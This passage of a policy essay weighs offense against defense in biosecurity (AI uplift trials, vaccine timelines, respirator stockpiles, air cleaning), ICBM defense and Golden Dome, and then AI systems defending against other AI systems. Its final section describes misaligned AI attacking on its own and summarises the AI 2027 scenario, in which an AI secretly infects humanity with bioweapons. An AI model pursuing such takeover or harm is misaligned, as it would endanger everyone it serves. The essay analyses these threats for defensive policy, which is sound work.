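This is evidence against a dramatic effect, but nine successes are too few to measure a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

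Other results in the same trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the doubling that Amodei cited but falls just short of the tripling, though he was citing different measurements.

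The trial is weak evidence about later models, and those in use by December 2026 were several generations newer. It also doesn't show what AI would do for a trained biologist, or for a novice who had learned to question a model's answers. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't measure whether AI helps people acquire equipment and materials, or how hard that step is without it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Attacks did not rise in the years when sequencing became cheap, but almost all of those years came before these models, so they don't answer these questions either.

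### From a vaccine design to a vaccinated population

On the defender's side, the usual answer is that AI will design the vaccine. In 2020, people designed one in two days:

| Step | Days after the genome became public on January 11, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| A regulator authorizes the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech | 326 |

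The dates for Moderna come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The last figure comes from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. COVID-19 had killed 1.6 million people by the time of the first authorization, and an AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

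Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines quickly because they had studied related coronaviruses for almost two decades and already knew which part of the virus to show to the immune system. For an engineered pathogen without close relatives, finding that part could take months, and AI might save much more time in that case. But researchers would still have to test whether the AI's suggestions work.

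CEPI estimates that developers could cut vaccine development time to 250–300 days by combining the best practices of 2020. To reach 100 days, it proposes about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine, eight to test it in people, and one for emergency approval. Most of the saving comes from changing what regulators require. In 2020 they waited for Phase III trials, in which tens of thousands of volunteers get a vaccine or a placebo and researchers count who falls ill. Sarah Gilbert, who led the design of the Oxford vaccine, says in CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit* that a 100-day goal leaves no time for such trials.

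Regulators would instead approve the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it produced a strong immune response, and collect evidence of protection afterward. An immune response doesn't prove that a vaccine protects people, so regulators would risk approving one that works poorly. A full response also takes 14 to 21 days to observe, and faster computers can't shorten that wait. CEPI hopes that researchers will find earlier signs of protection in the blood.

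The 100 days also leave out time at both ends. They start only after someone has detected and characterized the threat, according to *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026), an interview with CEPI's director of strategy. After the first authorization, manufacturers still have to make enough for everyone. Joe, Segireddy and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus-vectored vaccine*, describe large-scale supply as a goal for the "second hundred days." Manufacturers did well in 2020 partly because they invested in factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

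Rwanda responded much faster to Marburg virus in 2024. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within ten days of the outbreak's declaration. A candidate vaccine already existed, and the Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses. This is an encouraging precedent for known pathogens, but a pandemic could require billions of doses rather than a few thousand for one country.

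AI can help create more such head starts. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors progress toward the 100-day goal, sees much of AI's value in the years between pandemics, when researchers can use it to build libraries of candidate vaccines. IPPS (2026) cites VaxSeer, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that chose better flu strains for the yearly vaccine than the World Health Organization did in nine seasons out of ten. AI may also improve clinical trial design and help identify dangerous strains sooner. It helps much less with factories, refrigerated transport or people's willingness to take the vaccine. At least 20 vaccines against H5 bird flu are licensed somewhere in the world, but manufacturers grow many of them in chicken eggs, and a bird flu outbreak could disrupt the egg supply.

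IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) concludes that the 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas and that research funding has been falling. Diagnostic tests routinely miss the deadline. CEPI says it has secured $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion its new strategy needs.

### Defenses that work whatever the germ

Amodei's asymmetry applies to defenses organized after an attack, but Snyder-Beattie's plan relies as far as possible on defenses that are already in place and work without anyone knowing which germ is spreading. The plan has four "pillars": protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the fourth is ready.

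Pathogens are hardest to keep out of the body when they travel through the air people breathe. Snyder-Beattie's team compared ways of protecting that air. The protection factor in this table is the ratio of particles in the air outside a mask to those inside it, so a factor of 100 means that 1% get through.

| Type | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
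| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to more than 1,000 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |

An elastomeric respirator is a rubber or silicone mask that seals against the face and draws air through replaceable filters. The team favors it because it protects far better than an N95 for about the same daily cost, and one set of filters can last six months. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear masks that cut particles by a factor of 100, only one particle in 10,000 gets from one to the other, provided the masks also filter exhaled air.

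A respirator stockpile could be fairly small. Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to run power plants, water systems, hospitals and other vital services range from 12 million to 45 million. The team thinks 30 million respirators would cost less than $500 million. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the price might fall to $10 each and that respirators could last 20 years in storage. At that price, supplying all 340 million or so Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over 20 years, compared with the roughly $10 billion a year he says the country spends on missile defense.

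A million-dollar attack would still be far cheaper than a $3.4 billion stockpile, but the cost ratio looks much better for the defender with each additional germ. If an attacker switches to a second germ, the defender can use the same respirators but would need a second vaccine. Germs can evolve to escape an antibody, and an attacker can choose one for which no vaccine exists, but making a particle that passes through a good filter is much harder.

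The second pillar is meant to give people somewhere safe to take their masks off. Filters can remove particles from a building's air, and ultraviolet light or the vapor of certain glycols, a family of common industrial chemicals, can kill germs in it. The team hopes that ordinary people could use household or stockpiled materials to cut the germs in a building's air by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 within two weeks. It calls some of the homemade methods speculative and wants researchers to test whether they work and are safe.

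The main idea for detection is to sequence all the genetic material in wastewater samples, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. SecureBio, a nonprofit, was doing this at 31 sites in 19 American cities in November 2025. Snyder-Beattie's team wants a system that recognizes any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If cases double every three days, that means noticing it when about one person in 1,000 has been infected, or eight million people worldwide.

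A month's warning is not enough for the fourth pillar. Even if a vaccine arrived on day 100, masks and clean buildings would have to hold back the outbreak for at least 70 days beyond that month, and then for about 100 more while factories made enough doses. The plan therefore depends heavily on the first two pillars.

### Cleaner air and fewer infections

Researchers found during the COVID-19 pandemic that high-efficiency (HEPA) filters could cut the amount of virus in a room's air by up to 99%. Trials testing whether air cleaning reduces illness have so far had much less impressive results.

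British researchers gave portable HEPA filters to 48 nursing homes, compared them with 47 homes that had none, and found no reduction in winter respiratory infections among more than 1,100 residents, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*. Outside experts blamed the way the homes used the filters. Joseph Allen, who studies air quality at Harvard, said the trial showed that "a small HEPA filter that's turned off doesn't work." The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time, and staff usually chose the lowest setting to reduce the noise. One resident kept switching off the nearest unit to save electricity.

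A rough calculation supports him. If ventilation replaces a room's air *v* times an hour and a filter cleans it *k* times, the filter leaves *v*/(*v* + *k*) of the virus that would otherwise be there. Allen and another expert estimated that these filters cleaned the air once or twice an hour. If ventilation replaced the air once an hour, the filters would have removed 50–67% of the virus while running. If they ran only a fifth of the time, the average reduction would have been 10–13%, which a trial could easily miss. A filter that ran constantly and cleaned the air five times an hour, the rate the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, would have removed 83%.

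The trial was still a fair test of what happens when busy staff receive filters without much support. Its results are discouraging for a plan that relies on nursing homes to run noisy machines every day, but less so for equipment built into a ventilation system.

Ultraviolet lamps need less attention from staff. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so engineers aim them at the upper part of a room, where air circulates through the beam. In a trial in four Australian care homes, parts of the homes with the lamps on had 3.81 infections per six-week cycle, against 4.17 with the lamps off. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports this as no reduction. A secondary analysis that the researchers chose afterward found 0.32 fewer infections per week. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026),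 by two of the researchers, Shoubridge and Rogers, describes this as a significant reduction.

The main result deserves more weight, because researchers who try several analyses are likely to find a favorable one by chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4.17 to 3.81, or about 9%, a trial would need nearly 4,000 infections, and more if they came in clusters, as they do in nursing homes. This trial recorded just under 600, according to Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers. The lamps were also only in common areas, so they couldn't stop people from infecting each other in bedrooms.

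Far-UVC lamps emit a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the skin, so they could shine directly into occupied rooms. Evidence from people is still missing. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in Canadian care homes. Veeva's *Far UVC Light Devices in Long Term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections* lists three homes, where groups of 18 to 36 residents get either far-UVC lamps or placebo lights in their common areas. DecenTrialz's *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections* lists a French trial of ultraviolet devices, with an estimated 1,200 participants, that was due to end in June 2026. Neither trial appears to have reported results.

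If most buildings had clean air, even a modest cut in transmission could end some outbreaks. A 30% cut would end an outbreak in which each case normally infects 1.3 others, because it brings that number down to 0.91. If each case infects three others, the same cut leaves 2.1, and the outbreak keeps growing. Air cleaning that is enough to end an ordinary flu season might therefore only slow an engineered pandemic.

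### Objections to the four pillars

Respirators protect only while people wear them. Snyder-Beattie concedes that health workers dislike elastomeric masks, which look frightening, muffle speech and collect moisture. Someone who wears a mask with a protection factor of 100 for 90% of their time in contaminated air still inhales about 11% of the particles, so the real protection factor is about nine. To get a factor of 50, they would have to wear it 99% of the time. Snyder-Beattie's team replies that people would be careful if infection meant almost certain death. That is plausible for a disease that kills quickly, but less convincing for one that spreads for months before anyone falls seriously ill, which is why the plan also needs early detection.

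Supply is another problem. Stockpiled respirators count as a deployed defense only if they can reach workers in time, and the team aims to deliver them to most of the world's critical workers within 24 hours. Snyder-Beattie answers that a private group could buy 30 million masks for $300 million at the hoped-for price, without waiting for governments. But someone must also keep a current list of the workers, maintain the masks, and deliver them during a crisis in which drivers may be afraid to leave home, which is probably harder than buying them.

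The plan may also define essential workers too narrowly. Estimates of their number vary almost fourfold, and a stockpile of 30 million would cover only two-thirds of the workers in the highest estimate. Nurses and other essential workers may also refuse to go to work if their families have no protection. These are reasons for a larger stockpile, which would still be cheap by the standards of national defense.

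Germs that live in animals or in the environment are harder to deal with. H5N1 bird flu has infected more than 950 people and killed about 475 of them over two decades, and has spread through American dairy herds. Masks worn by people don't stop the virus from spreading among cattle, and infected animals could start new outbreaks after people stopped wearing them.

The extreme case is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, so they could infect people, animals and plants and persist in soil and dust. Nobody has made one, and many scientists have warned against trying. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic between 10% and 80%. After a release, the outdoor air itself might be contaminated, so masking infected people wouldn't remove the source, and cutting exposure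 100-fold might not be enough. His team suggests better respirators and buildings kept at slightly higher pressure than the outdoors with filtered air. These might keep people alive for a while, but they wouldn't save crops or forests.

Amodei supports work on air cleaning, protective equipment and rapid vaccine development, but he expects prevention to remain the main defense until defensive technology improves. He wants AI companies to block dangerous requests and governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For mirror bacteria, prevention is the better choice because no one has created them yet.

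Stockpiling respirators is cheap and does little harm, so a moderate chance that they would work is enough to justify buying them. A government would need much stronger evidence before it removed safeguards on AI or DNA synthesis because it had a stockpile, and nobody has collected most of that evidence.

### Trials, drills and audits

Trials of air cleaning should record how much clean air each room received, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a failed trial means the technology doesn't work or the equipment was turned off. Researchers could equip whole schools or care homes, including bedrooms, and count laboratory-confirmed infections. If buildings with five extra air changes an hour had half as many infections as similar buildings, the case for the second pillar would be strong. If the difference were small, supporters would have to explain where people were being infected.

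The novice trial is worth repeating for each major generation of models, with several hundred participants, including some who have scientific training. Governments may need to keep some of the results secret, but they could publish whether the success rate has risen.

Vaccine makers can also practice. In *Securing the Future*, CEPI promises to build, test and demonstrate the capabilities that the 100-day goal requires. The most informative exercise would start without notice, use a real virus from a family for which no finished vaccine exists, and continue until a factory had produced doses fit for a clinical trial. Organizers could then publish how many days each step took. If AI cut design from 20 days to two but manufacturing still took 60, they would know to direct new funding to manufacturing.

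Detection systems are hard to judge by their track records. BioWatch, a US program that samples city air for dangerous germs, has run more than seven million tests and raised 149 alarms, none of which came from an attack. There may have been no attacks to detect, so this record is little evidence of whether BioWatch would catch one. Evaluators could instead send wastewater-monitoring laboratories samples containing a harmless genetic sequence, without telling them about it, and measure how rare the sequence can be before the laboratories miss it.

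An auditor could test a respirator stockpile by opening boxes at random, checking the seals and filters, and having the owners deliver masks to a sample of power and water workers within a day. Observers would check the fit and record how long the workers kept the masks on over a week of normal shifts. Losses at each stage compound. If 80% of a stockpile of 30 million passed inspection, 70% of those arrived in time and 70% of the recipients wore them properly, the stockpile would protect about 11.8 million workers, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate of how many the United States would need.

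## Nuclear missiles: what missile defense had to prove

In 1985, the US government stated what missile defense would have to show before the government would rely on it. Supporters of a new defense rarely set such a standard in advance. Engineers have since produced four decades of evidence that anyone can compare with it.

### Nitze's three criteria

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. On February 20, 1985, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia that set three conditions for deploying anything SDI produced. Arms Control Wonk (2010) lists them as feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin:

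- **Feasible, or effective:** the defense must work against the missiles it would face.
- **Survivable:** it must keep working when the enemy attacks the defense itself. Otherwise, as Time reported Nitze's argument, the defenses would be "tempting targets," and an enemy in a crisis would have a reason to strike them first.
- **Cost-effective at the margin:** adding to the defense must cost less than adding enough offense to overcome it. In other words, the cost ratio at the margin must be below one.

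Nitze needed the cost condition because he wanted to combine defense with disarmament. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech describes his plan, which began with ten years of deep cuts in offensive nuclear weapons, moved gradually to non-nuclear defenses, and might end with no nuclear weapons. Soviet officials argued that SDI would instead force them to build more missiles. They would have had much less reason to build them if each new missile cost them more than it cost the United States to stop it.

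Congress wrote survivability and cost-effectiveness into law later in 1985. General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, expected the government to be able to decide on deployment by the early 1990s, according to a press clipping published by the Reagan Library (2025). Early designs put many interceptors on each of a few large satellites, which would have been easy targets. A later design, Brilliant Pebbles, gave each interceptor a small satellite with its own sensors. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) notes that this removed the need for separate satellites to detect launches and direct the interceptors.

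Brilliant Pebbles was more survivable, but nobody showed that it met the other two conditions, and the United States never deployed it. The government closed SDI in 1993. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so it is hard to say how much the criteria contributed to that decision.

### Three chances to stop a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies more than 5,500 kilometers. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers of how well the United States could stop North Korean ICBMs, describes three phases in which a defender can try to intercept one:

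| Phase | Length | What helps the defender | What helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines burn | about 3–5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads are still on the missile | Interceptors must be nearby and launch almost at once |
| Midcourse: the warhead coasts through space | 20–30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts | Light decoys follow the same path as the warhead |
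| Terminal: the warhead falls through the atmosphere | under a minute | Air slows the light decoys | Each defensive site protects only a small area |

To hit a missile during its boost phase, an interceptor launched from land, sea or air must usually start within about 500 kilometers of the intercept point. For many North Korean launches, that point is over China. Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem, but they circle the Earth at low altitude, so at any moment almost all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time.

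The American Physical Society estimates that at least 400 orbiting interceptors would be needed to have one within reach of a single Hwasong-15, a liquid-fueled North Korean missile. Ten such missiles launched together would require 4,000. The newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the Hwasong-15, which raises the numbers to 1,600 for one missile and 16,000 for ten. These estimates assume that interceptors launch almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision would raise the number for ten Hwasong-18s to 36,000.

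In midcourse, the defender has more time but may not know what to hit. There is no air in space to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon travels exactly like a heavy warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead in a balloon and release many empty ones, so the defender has to shoot at all of them. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could also blind the defender's radars. The atmosphere strips away light decoys, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

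### How many interceptors each warhead needs

The United States has one system for defending its mainland against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits a warhead is

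1 − 0.45ⁿ

It takes four interceptors to get above a 95% chance of stopping a warhead (95.9%) and six to get above 99% (99.2%). At four per warhead, the whole system could engage 11 warheads.

Stopping every warhead in an attack is harder. With four interceptors for each of ten warheads, the chance of stopping all ten is 66%. Raising it to 99% takes nine interceptors per warhead, or 90 in total, about twice as many as the United States has.

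The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently, which is its weakest assumption. Interceptors of the same design can share a flaw, and if one mistakes a balloon for the warhead, the others probably will too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a problem that makes every interceptor miss. To keep the average success rate at 55%, each interceptor must hit about 69% of the time when that problem is absent.

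| Interceptors fired at one warhead | Chance of a hit if failures are independent | Chance of a hit with a 20% risk of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 4 | 96% | 79% |
| 6 | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 80% |

With the shared problem, no number of interceptors can raise the chance above 80%. The two cases look identical when the defender fires a single interceptor. The system has fired a salvo in only one test, with two interceptors, so its record contains almost no information about how often failures coincide.

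### What the tests tested

Twenty tests are also too few to establish the 55% figure. The true success rate under test conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. A 95% chance of stopping one warhead could therefore require anywhere from three to eight interceptors, even if their failures are independent.

The tests were easier than a war would be. Only two used ICBM-range targets. In every successful test, the organizers chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use that difference to tell them apart. As of 2021, no test had included the more complex countermeasures that the Pentagon's testing office considers necessary for realism. An enemy would choose the time of launch and try to make the decoys convincing.

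Each test costs $200–300 million, and the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, regards successful tests as a way to discourage other countries from building missiles. That gives it a reason to avoid tests it might fail, even though it would learn the most from them.

The Missile Defense Agency reports 92 hits in 112 attempts across all its programs between 2001 and 2021, or 82%. But that total includes programs built to stop slower missiles with shorter ranges. The relevant record for judging whether the United States could stop an ICBM is the ground-based system's 11 hits in 20 attempts.

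The American Physical Society concludes that the system can't be expected to give reliable protection within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The agency disputed the original 2022 version of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, finding that the full system has demonstrated it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Both assessments still limit the system to small attacks with simple decoys.

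### The latest plan, Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defense, now called Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any country, including Russia and China. He first put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term," which ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

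Officials have since described a narrower first goal and a later completion date. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who directs the program, said it would prioritize defending against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes meant to kill US leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls this the first public account of how the Pentagon realistically plans to carry out the order. The Pentagon aims to have a first working version by the summer of 2028 and to finish in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

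Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. These figures cover different periods and probably different systems. CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon kept its design secret and refused requests for briefings. In November, senators who oversee defense spending called for an independent cost estimate.

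CBO's design includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $743 billion over 20 years and could engage ten ICBMs launched together, or about $74 billion per ICBM, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The American Physical Society puts the price of one more ICBM at about $20 million, based on an American model. On these figures, the defender would pay roughly 3,700 times as much as the attacker. Nitze required the defender to pay less.

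The American Physical Society's own estimate of the ratio is about 1,000 to one. The society says cheaper rockets and satellites might cut the defender's costs by a factor of ten or more. But CBO already assumes very cheap launches, which make up less than 5% of its total, so most further savings would have to come from the satellites. Even if the defense cost a tenth of CBO's estimate and an ICBM, with its warhead and launcher, cost ten times what the society assumes, the ratio would be about 37 to one.

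Ground-based interceptors do better but still fail the test. The existing ones cost about $70 million each, so firing four at a warhead costs $280 million, 14 times the price of the missile. Each balloon that the defender can't tell from a warhead costs the defender another $280 million.

An enemy could also shoot down or sabotage orbiting interceptors, perhaps while the United States was still putting the first ones in place. The interceptors' effectiveness is unknown. Twelve companies passed ground tests of components in 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. The first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole checked its software and its links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

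Guetlein does accept a limit on spending. "We cannot protect this nation and bankrupt it at the same time," he said, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome*. But affordability is a weaker condition than Nitze's, because a country may be able to afford a $185 billion system that an enemy can defeat for $1 billion.

### The case for a limited defense

Supporters can answer that Nitze's cost condition was meant for a rival that could keep adding missiles. North Korea is poor, and the United States might choose to outspend it a hundred to one. An accidental launch doesn't involve an arms race. If a single warhead would kill a million people in a city, a defense with a 50% chance of stopping it would save 500,000 lives on average.

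The small attacks that supporters have in mind may still be too large for today's system. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, collect some estimates. One missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, a limited strike by Russia or China could involve 60, and a rogue Russian submarine could fire about 100. At four interceptors per warhead, the existing 44 could cover the accidental launch, but only if there were no convincing decoys. (Lamb and Grego also led the American Physical Society's study, so their article isn't an independent check on it.)

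Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done well in combat. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. Of the 60 or so that continued, Israel and the United States appear to have stopped 60–80%. Combat is better evidence than a scripted test, though Iran had given advance warning. But ICBM warheads fly more than twice as fast, and many of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless. An 80% success rate was good enough against ordinary explosives, but it would let through an average of two out of every ten nuclear warheads aimed at cities.

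The best argument for an imperfect defense may be that it makes an attacker unsure of success. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defenses deter attacks and give leaders time and options in a crisis. Suppose an enemy wants to destroy five command posts with one warhead each, and the defense stops half of all warheads. The chance that all five get through is about 3%. Firing four warheads at each post would raise the chance of destroying all five posts to 72%, but a 20-warhead attack looks much more like the start of a full nuclear war, which the enemy may have hoped to avoid.

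The same defense would hardly reduce the threat from an enemy who only wants to destroy one city, no matter which. If that enemy fires ten warheads and the defense has a 50% chance of stopping each one, at least one gets through 99.9% of the time. Golden Dome's early focus on protecting leaders therefore makes more sense than its original promise to protect everyone.

### How rivals respond

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only a small defense against ICBMs. They hoped that if neither side could block the other's missiles, neither would need to keep building more.

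A weak defense can alarm a rival because the rival may have to retaliate with only the missiles that survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and expects a surprise attack to destroy 90 of them. A defense that can stop ten missiles is nearly useless against the full 100, but it might stop all ten survivors. The country could restore its ability to retaliate by building 200 more missiles, so that 30 survive. The same problem underlies the compound balance, in which protecting a country makes it safer for that country to attack.

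The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build a limited defense against states such as North Korea (Trachtenberg 2025, *Defending America*). In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the program's purpose. Russia has since announced several weapons designed to defeat American defenses. They include the Sarmat, a large ICBM that can carry many warheads and decoys, and gliding warheads that can maneuver. Two others, the Poseidon underwater drone and the Burevestnik cruise missile, are nuclear-powered and avoid ballistic missile defenses altogether. China appears to be building hundreds of new ICBM silos, and in 2021 it reportedly tested a gliding weapon that first entered orbit.

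It is hard to know how much of this the United States caused. Governments have other reasons to want new weapons, and blaming a rival's defenses is convenient. Trachtenberg, who favors stronger defenses, points out that the Obama administration held back from building defenses against Russia and China partly because it expected both to become more cooperative. Both countries expanded their arsenals anyway. The treaty didn't stop the arms race quickly either, since both superpowers kept adding long-range warheads for more than a decade after signing it.

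Russia prepared to overcome American defenses even though 44 unreliable interceptors could not have blocked a Russian attack. The American Physical Society explains that major weapons take ten years or more to develop and must stay useful for at least another ten, so military planners prepare for the best defense their rival might have in 20 years. Rivals can therefore respond to a defense long before it protects anyone.

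### The nuclear peace as evidence

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is an example of humanity keeping a terrible technology under control, but not of defense outpacing offense, because no country has ever had a defense that could stop a large nuclear attack.

Deterrence is part of the explanation. Governments that could not stop the missiles threatened to retaliate, which gave their rivals a strong reason not to attack. Leaders also showed restraint when they had less to fear. American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean or Vietnam wars, though neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any.

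Luck mattered too. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on American warning screens as if it were real. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm.

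Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war. In 1979 the Americans checked other sensors and found no attack, and in 1983 Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do. Each time, people had at least a few minutes to doubt the warning. Many boost-phase designs would remove that pause for the defender, because orbiting interceptors would have to launch about a minute after the enemy's missile. Launching them by mistake would be far less serious than launching a nuclear missile, but it could send dozens of interceptors toward China or Russia during a crisis.

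The length of the peace is also weaker evidence than it seems, even before accounting for survivorship bias, because 81 years without nuclear war rule out only a yearly chance of war above about 3.6%.

Deterrence kept the risk of nuclear attack down by threatening retaliation against governments that had cities to lose and could usually be identified after an attack. A lone attacker with a pathogen may not meet those conditions.

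## AI systems as defenders against other AI systems

An AI system has no cities to lose, so threats of retaliation may not restrain it. Optimists usually expect other AI systems to stop it. Some attacks would come from people using AI, like the PaperCut hacker. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also attack without anyone asking it to. Defensive AI could help against both, but there is far more evidence about hackers, and that evidence may not apply to misaligned AI.

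### What the optimists expect

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, summarized the argument in January 2024 when he told TIME that "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He expected that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter good ones would take it down, as police and armies deal with violent people. He wanted companies to release their models as widely as possible because he expected open research to move fastest and keep "the bad guys" behind. He also thought that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that nobody would buy an AI with that desire.

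LeCun's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would lack if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and the police still have a legal monopoly. But police usually win because they outnumber a gunman and because one gunman can do only limited harm. An AI might not be outnumbered or so limited in the harm it could do.

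His argument for openness also has a gap. Publishing a model gives it to both sides on the same day, so defenders need some advantage other than a better model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, suggests several for computer security: defenders far outnumber attackers, own more of the chips that run AI, and can check their software before releasing it. These are real advantages against criminals, but whether they would work against a misaligned AI depends on how much computing power it could get.

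Vitalik Buterin relies less on AIs fighting other AIs. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) discusses his plan, which ranges from fortifications and satellite internet to vaccine platforms. He made a more detailed case in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

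Buterin (2025) objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the AI 2027 scenario gives one side superhuman powers and leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are now, even though it also has people curing cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

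Buterin thinks such measures could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. For example, better air might cut it by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Each measles case infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would just about stop measles, while a factor of 10 would leave each case infecting 1.2 to 1.8 people. Trials of air cleaning haven't come close to showing a fourfold cut in infections, though Buterin has much better equipment in mind.

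His defenses also work only if Consensus-1 does not control every local police force and army, cannot hack all their defenses at once, and cannot persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. To help people resist such persuasion, he wants them to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what they read. He calls his approach "armor the sheep," in contrast to hunting down every wolf, which would require worldwide surveillance. He describes his arguments as speculative and still favors slowing the development of superintelligence.

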